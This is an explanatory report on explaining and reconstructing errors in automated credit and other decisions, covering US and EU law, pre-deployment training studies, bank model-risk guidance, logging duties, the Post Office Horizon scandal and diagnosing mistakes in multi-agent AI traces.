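American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before opaque models became a concern. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and requiring lenders to state their reasons makes discrimination harder to hide. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) quotes Regulation B, which implements the Act. A lender that refuses an application must give "specific" reasons, indicate the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It may tick reasons on the regulation's sample form only if they meet this standard.

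American law also requires a faithful explanation, but the explanation can be short. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A list of such factors can reveal that a lender considered something it should not have, but it is much less useful to someone trying to show that the lender had its facts wrong.

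The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. Circular 2023-03 covered models that draw on unusual data, some of it collected by tracking consumers. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), lenders had to give the specific reason even if it would surprise the applicant. If a model marked an applicant down because of where she shops, the lender could not give a vaguer reason instead.

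The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It explained in a Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also planned to cut its enforcement to what the statutes require. The Bureau criticized much of its past guidance in the notice for going beyond the law, but it did not say this about either circular. Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

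None of this changed what a lender must tell an applicant. The circulars only interpreted the law, and the statutes, Regulation B and its official commentary remain unchanged (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). A lender still breaks the regulation if it refuses someone without giving accurate reasons, even if its model is too opaque to yield them. The Bureau is less likely to act, but other regulators, state attorneys general and the applicant's lawyer still can. The lawyer can even use the circulars' reasoning. The National Consumer Law Center gives the example of a 2017 Supreme Court case that cited federal guidance withdrawn in 2011.

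*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. This could be a mistaken reference to the older circular, which also dates from May, and a new circular of this kind would fit badly with the Bureau's policy on guidance. The duty under Regulation B would be the same whether or not the new circular exists.

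The Bureau changed Regulation B itself in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes three main changes, in effect since 21 July, and none is to the duty to give reasons. But one affects what an applicant can do with those reasons. The Bureau removed all references to *disparate impact*, the idea that a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory if it disadvantages one group more than others. Suppose a lender tells a woman that it refused her because of a gap in employment, and such gaps are more common among women. She gets the same letter as before, but under the new rule the effect on women no longer gives her a claim under the Act. Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether the courts will agree.

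A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers the information in credit files. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a credit score, it may have to disclose the key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance. There are generally no more than four, according to a note in a withdrawn CFPB circular (2023). The lender must also tell the applicant which credit bureau supplied the report, and that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it.

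### What our applicant would hear

Which of these explanations would help her depends on why she wants one. Wachter and colleagues named three things people might want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a better result next time. If she only wants to apply again, she can tell roughly what to work on from "missed payments." To appeal, she needs to know exactly what the lender believed about her, so that she can attach the bank statements that prove it wrong. Or she may just want to know whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

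Here is roughly what she would learn under each law, if the lender did the minimum.

| Source of the duty | What she would learn | Would it expose the other woman's payments? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, explanation of the decision | The lender used her income, debts and missed payments, and would have approved her with at most one missed payment | Possibly, since she missed only one |
| GDPR, access to her data | Her file shows three missed payments | Yes, if she checks it |
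| AI Act, Article 86 (once usable) | A model scored her, an officer applied a cut-off, and missed payments were the main element | Probably not, unless the lender gives the number |
| Regulation B | "Missed payments" | Probably not, since she did miss one |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Which credit bureau supplied her report, and her right to a free copy | Yes, if she orders the report and reads it |

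The explanation does little to help a loan applicant find the error. In both Europe and America, she is most likely to discover it by looking at her own data. The law could make the explanation more useful by requiring lenders to state the value they used along with the factor. This would cost them almost nothing, since they already have the value.

The advantage of the American letter is that the lender owes it to everyone it refuses, while the fuller European explanation goes only to people who ask. CK's experience may discourage people from asking. Her case concerned a contract for €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment.

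The regimes differ more for other kinds of error. Suppose the file was right and the officer misread the applicant's score of −0.9 as falling below the cut-off of −1.0. Under Regulation B, the lender would still list factors, and the list might look reasonable. Article 86 would require the lender to describe the model's role in the decision. Whoever wrote that the model scored her −0.9 and that the lender approves anyone at −1.0 or above would probably notice the mistake before posting the letter. CK found a similar clue when her score was inconsistent with the refusal.

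The farmer who falls behind every summer and catches up after the harvest would do best under the GDPR. Her file contains no errors to correct, but once she knows that the lender counts missed payments without regard to the season, she can explain why that misrepresents her. If the decision was automated, she can also insist that a person consider her explanation. A refused applicant in America can give the lender the same explanation, but neither of the two credit laws requires anyone to reconsider her case.

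No regime would help her much if the fault lay in the training data or the cut-off. She has a right to see her own records, but not the repayment records of the thousands of people the model learned from, or the calculation behind the −1.0. A court might order a company to disclose such evidence if she sued for damages, but she would first need a reason to suspect it existed.

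## What has to be understood before a system goes into use

Unlike a refused applicant, the lender can ask its provider about the records the model learned from and check its own cut-off before it refuses anyone. For its staff to answer questions later, it must also find out several other things by then, few of which concern the model's inner workings.

### What pathologists wanted to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and her colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasoning behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset what the model was good and bad at, what its developers had designed it to do best, and what its "point of view" was, such as whether it tended to grade cancers as more or less severe. The pathologists compared this with what they know about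 a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to put this information into training materials, but the developers did not have all of it. Pathologists wanted to know how accurate the model was on particular kinds of difficult sample, which nobody could work out because nobody had labelled the samples by kind. Individual engineers knew about odd mistakes, such as a prediction that only half of a gland was cancerous, but no one had collected them. A deployer that asks its provider such questions may also find that the provider doesn't know the answers, which is worth learning before the model goes into use.

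The model's accuracy figures alone were of little use to the pathologists, who did not know their own accuracy on the same cases. When the team compared the model's accuracy with the pathologists', it found that the model could help them avoid mistaking the mildest group of cancers for the next one up. The training materials therefore included the advice that a pathologist who was unsure between the two groups should think carefully if the model chose the milder one.

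### Six things to find out

A lender has similar needs. Each kind of knowledge lets the loan officer answer a different question later, but she usually needs to know much less than the lender does.

| What to find out | Question it helps answer later | What the officer must know | What the lender must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Was the model meant for someone like me? | Which applicants she should not score with it | The provider's stated purpose, and whether the lender's own use fits it |
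| Training data and population | Did it learn from people like me? | Which groups the data barely covered, and which facts the model never receives | Where the records came from, which years they cover and who is missing |
| Error rates by type and group | How often is it wrong about people like me? | Rough rates for the applicants she sees | Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals for each group, and how many cases the figures rest on |
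| Known failure conditions | Could you have seen this coming? | A short list of warning signs | The tests behind the list, including those that found nothing |
| Meaning of a score | What did my score say about me? | Which direction is good, where the cut-off is, and roughly how many people with that score repay | Repayment rates at each score, and the reasons for the cut-off |
| When and how to override | Why did you follow it? | What evidence justifies a departure, and whom to ask | How its officers compare with the model, and who has authority to depart from it |

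The lender has to work out what a score means. If a default costs it nine times what a repaid loan earns, as in the earlier example, it breaks even when 90 of every 100 borrowers repay, so its cut-off belongs at the score where borrowers repay at that rate. The lender also has to know what the provider counted as a default. If the provider included anyone who fell 90 days behind, the farmer who catches up every autumn resembles people whom the training data recorded as defaulters even if they repaid in full. The officer can leave this work to others, but she needs to know that a score of −0.9 is better than −1.0.

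A list of failure conditions can easily become too long to remember or too vague to use. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide which groups of inputs are worth teaching as failure patterns. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fall within a group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong results in the group divided by the number of right ones.

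In the earlier example, the model made 100 errors on 10,000 applicants, and 60 of those errors concerned the 200 people who had recently changed jobs. The coverage of that group is 60%, and its error ratio is 60/140, or about 0.43. For everyone else, the ratio is 40/9,760, or about 0.004. A single warning about job-changers would therefore alert officers to most of the model's mistakes. Stringham and colleagues required a ratio of at least 0.5 in their own tests, which would have excluded this group, but they point out that the right threshold depends on the stakes. A lender should probably set a lower one.

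To decide when officers should override the model, the lender needs to know how often each is wrong. Suppose its officers judge applicants correctly 80% of the time. If they decided all 10,000 cases themselves, they would make 2,000 mistakes, compared with the model's 100. But if they took over only the 200 job-changers, they would make 40 mistakes there instead of the model's 60, and the total would fall from 100 to 80. An officer whose employer only tells her to use her judgement can't know whether her overrides add mistakes or remove them. She can also override the model without these statistics if she has evidence that an input is wrong, such as bank statements that show one missed payment where the file shows three.

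### Whether teaching people helps

Twenty pathologists received Google's training materials and then graded biopsies with and without the model over eight weeks. Of the 17 who answered questions afterwards, nine mentioned the advice about the two mildest groups. With the model's help, these nine averaged 78% accuracy and the other eight 72%. Without it, the averages were similar (71% and 69%). Cai and colleagues made this comparison only after the study had ended, and more attentive pathologists may have both remembered the advice and made better use of the model. It is also a little worrying that eight of the 17 did not mention the most important advice, even though they had received a summary every week.

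Stringham and colleagues tested teaching more directly, though with quiz questions and an old language model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Their 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, participants said whether they would use the model to answer it. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating when the model would fail. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they did not fit. The study had no untaught group, so some of the overall improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

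In an earlier experiment with the same descriptions, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues found that teaching did not make people's final answers more accurate. The two results are compatible, because someone can know that the model will probably get a question wrong and still not know the answer. A loan officer who has learned to distrust the scores of applicants who have changed jobs also needs another way to assess them, such as calling the new employer.

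General training in AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations were unaltered. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Because the researchers planted the errors, no course could have taught the doctors where to expect them.

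People can benefit from a model they know nothing about. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections more accurately with a supposed AI aid that was right 86% of the time, although nobody had told them anything about it. But the students were the most likely to accept its wrong answers, and the least experienced doctors came next. Both groups have less knowledge to check it against than experienced doctors do, so they may gain more from a list of its weak points. In Stringham and colleagues' study, too, people without a graduate-level background in computer science gained more from the teaching.

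### Who in the organisation needs which part

Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, describe four kinds of user, based on machine learning projects at the European Central Bank. (Two of them worked there, but the views are their own.)

*Data scientists* build and run the model, and need to check that it relies on sensible features and not on accidental patterns. *Business experts* act on its recommendations and may have to defend them in an audit, so they need to understand individual results in fairly non-technical terms. *High-stakes decision-makers* choose whether to adopt the model. They can ignore individual results, but they need to know how much the model would improve the work, how likely it is to make errors and how serious the consequences could be. *End users*, Mougan and colleagues' term for the fourth group,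 use the final product or feel its effects. They include members of the public who rely on the bank's statistics, and they need consistent quality and advance notice of big changes. In this scheme, the loan officer would be a business expert and the lender's head of credit a high-stakes decision-maker.

Mougan and colleagues suggest introducing a model alongside the existing process so the experts can get used to it. This would also let the lender compare the model directly with its officers before the model affects anyone.

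The four groups cannot learn everything separately. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). They found that the people who build a model, those who try to break it and those who use it negotiate an understanding of it among themselves. For example, only the provider's engineer may know that the training data contained no farmers, and only the loan officer may know that many local applicants are farmers.

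### Making time for explanations

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, studied two manufacturers and concluded that explaining a model's output is often teamwork. One makes pumps and uses a model to flag unusual sensor readings from its customers' sites. A data analyst can tell which readings caused a warning, and a service technician can tell whether they indicate a fault or a rare but normal state. Once the two understand a new kind of fault, they add a rule for it to an older program, where other technicians can look up the reason for each alarm.

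The other company, a German carmaker, was testing software that predicts breakdowns. The software gave so many false alarms that the operators, who had to inspect the machine after each one, began to pool the warnings and decide which were urgent. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the software, because they feared operators would adjust it to give themselves less work. The operators thought key users would know too little about the individual machines. Only four people gave interviews at the carmaker, and much of what Herrmann describes was only under discussion among staff, so his cases don't show which arrangement leads to fewer errors.

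Managers have to decide when staff may stop to study a model's explanation and for how long. Suppose a loan officer handles 40 applications a day and needs five minutes to check each explanation properly. Checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes, and she would soon stop doing it. But if the lender already knows that most of the model's errors involve applicants who recently changed jobs, and they make up one applicant in 50, she can check only their explanations, about one a day.

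### What American bank regulators recommend

American bank regulators have treated much of this as ordinary risk management since 2011, when they issued guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators. Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Its validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. If an urgent business need forces the bank to use a model before validation is complete, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

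The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to change things. If someone at the lender found before launch that the model was wrong about 30% of job-changers, they would need the power to delay the launch.

A bank that buys a model may never receive its code or data. The Federal Reserve says the same principles still apply, so the bank should learn about the model's design, development data and performance, and check for itself whether the results are accurate. The Federal Reserve also notes, in brief guidance on documentation, that good records help a bank keep operating and follow up on recommendations and exceptions.

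Regulators cannot directly enforce the interagency guidance on model risk management. They wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it will not "alone" bring supervisory criticism, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They can still act if poor management of models leads to unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance defines a model as a "complex" method, so a bank might argue that a scoring formula with three inputs does not count. It also excludes generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications therefore has to rely on its general risk policies.

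Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes what the regulators left out of their new guidance, SR 26-2. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, discussed separate reporting lines for validators in detail, while SR 26-2 puts the quality of the review above the bank's organisational structure. SR 26-2 also drops the discussion of override analysis, the study of cases in which staff departed from the model's result. This is a pity, because these cases are one of the few ways a bank can learn whether its staff or its model makes better decisions. The regulators plan to ask banks about their use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, and may issue further guidance.

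A more basic problem for accountability is that the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank loses little when it refuses one person who would have repaid, so it could manage its model risk well by this standard and still know almost nothing about wrongful refusals.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act's requirements are binding, although those for credit scoring and other uses listed in Annex III do not apply until December 2027. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that cover much of what the lender needs to know. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect this accuracy or create risks. But they need to include performance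 for particular groups and information about the data only "when appropriate", and help with interpreting the output only "where applicable". A provider could probably use these qualifications to avoid mentioning job-changers, so the lender would do better to put its questions into the purchase contract.

According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to trusting it too readily. They should also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system.

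Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if a risk appears, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes the rule that overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority" as well as support. A loan officer who is not allowed to depart from the cut-off lacks this authority, however well she understands the model. The lender would have to give it to her or appoint someone else who has it.

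Article 4 of the Act, on staff training, covers AI systems at every level of risk and has applied since February 2025. The original *Article 4* required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, as the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, explains in *AI literacy*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, calls this a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That seems overstated, because "to their best extent" already referred to effort. Still, employers no longer have a required level to aim for, and a general course on AI, like the 20-hour one the doctors in Pakistan had taken, may well satisfy the new wording.

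### When the provider changes the model

Some of what people learn about a system before deployment goes out of date if the provider replaces the model, which could happen a month later. Stringham and colleagues examined language models' answers to a large set of school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong at least a third of the time on five types of problem, while the newer GPT-4o was wrong that often on only one. Someone who had learned the older model's weaknesses would have avoided the newer one for no good reason. Mougan and colleagues add that retraining can change the explanation for a model's decision on exactly the same case, so an applicant who reapplies with the same details could get a different reason.

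Outdated knowledge can even do harm. Suppose that after an update the lender's model still makes 100 errors per 10,000 applicants, so a lender that tracks only overall accuracy sees no change. But only 10 of those errors now concern the 200 job-changers, while 50 concern a group of 150 seasonal workers. Officers who continue to decide the job-changers' cases themselves will make 40 mistakes where the model would have made 10, and they won't know about the model's errors on seasonal workers.

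An update does not change the lender's reasons for using a model, the cost of a default or the officer's authority, but error rates, failure conditions and the meaning of a score need checking again. Rechecking is much quicker for a lender that did the work the first time, because it can run the same past applications, with known outcomes, through the old and new versions. If hardly any scores change, a short review may be enough.

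Several events should prompt the lender to look again:

- The provider retrains or replaces the model. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe changes that the provider had already planned at the initial assessment, and any software updates the system needs. The lender should secure notice of all other changes by contract.
- The lender changes how it uses the model, for example by offering a new type of loan, accepting a new group of applicants or moving the cut-off. SR 26-2 recommends considering additional analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose.
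- Conditions change outside the lender, as when a recession makes job changes more common.
- Results move outside limits that the lender set before launch. It might decide, for instance, to investigate if fewer than 90% of borrowers just above the cut-off repay.
- Officers keep overriding the model for the same kind of applicant, or complaints accumulate about one group. Herrmann recommends reconfiguring a system when staff have to make the same kind of correction too often.
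- An application from the fixed set gets a different score although the provider has announced no change.

The last of these matters most when a model runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can change it without the lender noticing. The lender can run its fixed set every week and, if the provider identifies versions, record which one scored each applicant. If the provider will neither announce changes nor identify versions, the lender can't be sure that the model it tested is still the one in use, and it should hesitate to let such a model refuse anyone.

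## The records needed to reconstruct an error

To explain one refusal, the lender needs to know what the model received, which version ran and what the officer did with the result, in addition to the results of its tests before launch. Much of the information about an individual decision is lost unless someone arranged in advance to save it.

Suppose the applicant whose file listed the other woman's missed payments complains six months after the refusal. By then the credit bureau has removed the two missed payments that were not hers. The provider has retrained the model, and each missed payment now counts 0.25 points against an applicant instead of 0.8. The lender saved neither the old file nor the old model. When it runs her application again, she passes with a score of −0.35, but the lender can't tell what has changed since the refusal.

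If the lender had the old file and the old model, it could have changed one at a time. The old model gives her −0.9 with the corrected file, and the new model gives her −0.85 with the wrong one, so either change alone would have got her the loan. The lender would learn that the false record led to her refusal. It would also learn that the old model had refused people who really had missed three payments but whom the new model would accept, so it should perhaps look at their cases too.

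### What to store for one decision

Here is what the lender would need to save, with the entries for this applicant.

| What to store | Her entry | What the lender could not settle without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input and its source | Three missed payments, from the credit bureau's report of 3 March | Whether the model received a false record, and from whom |
| The model version | Version 2.1 | Whether a later test uses the same model |
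| The prompt and any retrieved documents | None, because this model is a formula | What text a language model worked from |
| The configuration | Settings for borrowers with a monthly salary | Whether someone had set the model up wrongly |
| The output and any later processing | −2.5, with no adjustment | Whether another program altered the score |
| The threshold | −1.0 | Whether she would have passed at a different cut-off |
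| What the officer saw | The score, the cut-off and the main factor | Whether the screen misled the officer |
| What the officer did | Refused the loan without opening the explanation | Whether anyone checked the result |

The third row matters if the lender also uses a language model, for instance to summarise the letters in an applicant's file. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, including the lender's instructions. Many systems also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt. If someone has since edited the lender's policy manual, the same request will bring up different passages and may produce a different summary. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so even an identical prompt can give a different answer, and the lender has to save the answer itself.

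A complete record would have shown the lender which file to check and where it came from, but not that two of the payments belonged to someone else.

### When the supplier has the evidence

The lender may be unable to fill in this table on its own. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has to explain a decision, but that this organisation often does not hold the evidence. A decision comes out of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions, and different companies may control each of them. Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log its inputs and outputs, but often omit the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds and later processing.

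Our applicant's letter goes to the lender, but the credit bureau and the provider hold much of the evidence. The provider has no particular reason to keep records for the lender and some reason to withhold evidence of its own mistake.

The lender can deal with this in the purchase contract, which could specify what the provider records, how long it keeps the records, how quickly it must supply them and how much it can charge for them. The lender will have much less bargaining power after something has gone wrong. The price of records seems to have mattered in one of the worst failures of accountability for a computer system.

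### The Post Office and Horizon

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a branch accounting system that Fujitsu came to run. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, began to find that Horizon showed more cash than they had in the till. The Post Office blamed them for the shortfalls and prosecuted many. Around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The consequences for others ranged from repaying a small sum to going to prison, according to the Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

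A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office over Horizon, its branch accounting system. In Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects on accounts.

Every four or five weeks, a sub-postmaster had to count the branch's cash and stock and enter the totals. If they fell short of Horizon's figure, he had to make up the difference with his own money before the branch could trade in the next period, though he could ask for time to pay if it was £150 or more. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect told the court that this was deliberate. A sub-postmaster who disagreed could only phone a helpline. The Post Office still argued in court that the resulting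 accounts were settled between the two sides. Fraser answered that nobody can be criticised for accepting an entry when they have no choice.

Sub-postmasters could do little to find out what had gone wrong. They could print logs of their transactions on till rolls, but only for the previous 42 days, later extended to 60. One Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long a single day's roll from a busy branch would be. The logs also contained no information about the complicated systems behind the counter. Fraser concluded that sub-postmasters could not identify the causes of shortfalls without the Post Office's help, and the Post Office relied on Fujitsu to diagnose bugs.

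Fujitsu kept a much better record, an audit store meant to hold everything that happened in a branch, down to individual keystrokes. The store followed a principle called "write once, read many", under which people can read an entry repeatedly but never change it. The experts on both sides agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It used summaries from its own management systems instead. It had to request the audit data from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance. Some internal documents suggest that this discouraged the Post Office from asking.

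In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a phone bill of £76.09. The Post Office's management data recorded that the sub-postmaster had then reversed the payment, so the Post Office charged him for it. He paid, but he denied having reversed anything and brought in a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. When someone finally checked the audit data, it showed he was right. Most people would not hire an accountant over £76.09, and Fraser pointed out that if the sub-postmaster had paid without disputing the charge, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to.

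The Post Office objected that consulting the audit store for every correction would be slow and expensive. It was issuing more than 100,000 corrections a year, and the sub-postmasters' own expert agreed that checking them all would be disproportionate. Fraser accepted this, but saw no sensible reason not to check when a sub-postmaster disputed the figures, especially before a prosecution. This seems a good rule for AI systems too. The lender should save the record for every decision, but someone needs to read it only when there is a dispute or a reason to suspect a mistake.

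Fujitsu kept much less careful records of what its own staff did. Its engineers could insert transactions into a branch's accounts that looked as though the sub-postmaster had made them. Fujitsu kept no logs of what users with special privileges did before 2009, and until July 2015 its logs showed only when those users had logged on and off. Engineers used one especially powerful form of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, and the court could learn very little about why.

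Even existing records didn't help when people did not want to know what was in them. In internal notes from February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks. Other notes ruled out user error, but Fujitsu closed the case with a code that blamed the user. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point answer to criticisms of Horizon, but later that day a senior colleague told the investigators to stand down. Fraser compared the Post Office's attitude to maintaining that the earth is flat.

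Horizon was conventional software that did not use machine learning, and Fujitsu's engineers could trace its bugs when they looked for them. Sub-postmasters could not defend themselves because they had no access to the records. The Post Office could get the records but mostly didn't ask for them. An easily readable model would not have helped. Records matter even more with an opaque model, because an engineer who cannot follow the model's reasoning can at least use them to rerun the case with one detail changed.

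By late 2025, 9,100 people had been paid more than £1.2 billion in compensation, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. The inquiry has yet to publish its account of how things went wrong. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

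Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs for high-risk systems. All three are in the postponed sections, so they do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

Article 12 requires that a system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor how it operates in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

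This is much less than the table above lists. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a credit model, so a provider could log errors and unusual loads, argue that this covers the relevant risks, and leave out the cut-off and what the officer saw.

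The phrase about control also allows the gap that Jankov and Piernot describe. If the logs are on the provider's servers, the lender has nothing to keep, and Article 26(6) gives it no right to demand a copy. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Six months is also rather short. A sub-postmaster would have been far better off with six months of records than with 42 days, but our applicant might not discover the other woman's payments until a year later, when she applies for a mortgage. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the consumer the outcome.

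### Missing evidence and the new Product Liability Directive

Someone harmed by a model can also sue for damages, and European law is about to make this easier in some cases. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and holds manufacturers strictly liable for the harm a defect causes. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones.

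Suppose a system for calculating chemotherapy doses gives a patient far too much, and she sues the provider. She must prove that the system was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Article 9 lets a court order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

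Article 10 then lists cases in which the court presumes what she would otherwise have to prove:

- If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the system was defective.
- It presumes the same if the system broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product without the logging functions that the law requires.
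- It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.
- If proof would still be excessively difficult after disclosure, because of technical complexity for example, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble adds that she does not have to explain how the AI system works in order to show that proof is too difficult.

The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. But missing evidence now tends to hurt the provider, who could have kept better records, whereas in the Horizon cases it hurt the sub-postmasters.

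The directive would not have helped them, though, and it does not help a refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The outcome is also unclear if a provider has deleted its logs after the six months the AI Act requires. A claimant normally has three years to sue from when she learns of the harm, the defect and who is liable. By then the provider may truthfully say it has nothing to disclose, though she could still argue that proof is excessively difficult.

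A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault. The EU has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) note in *The accountability vacuum*.

### When an agent makes the mistake

The models discussed so far give one output per decision. An AI *agent* works through a task in many steps and may search the web, run programs, edit files or pass work to other agents. Its record has to include every step, with each request it sent to a tool and the result it got back. Finding the mistake is hard even when the record is complete.

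*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent correctly retrieved a table of box-office results. At step 16, another agent left out the film in tenth place and counted the eleventh instead. At step 19, the team answered five films, when the right number was six. That step only repeated the earlier result, so someone looking for the mistake has to compare step 16 with the table from step 12.

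Later steps can look worse than the step that caused the error. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". For example, an agent may click the wrong link early on, which looks harmless, and then spend many steps failing to recover. Someone who searches the log for error messages will find these failed recovery attempts but may miss the original mistake.

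In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a test of finding the mistake behind a failure. They defined a *decisive error* as one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and they chose the earliest when there were several. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total going through 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their answers, and the three sometimes disagreed until they had talked it through.

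Zhang and colleagues also asked language models to find the errors. They showed a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

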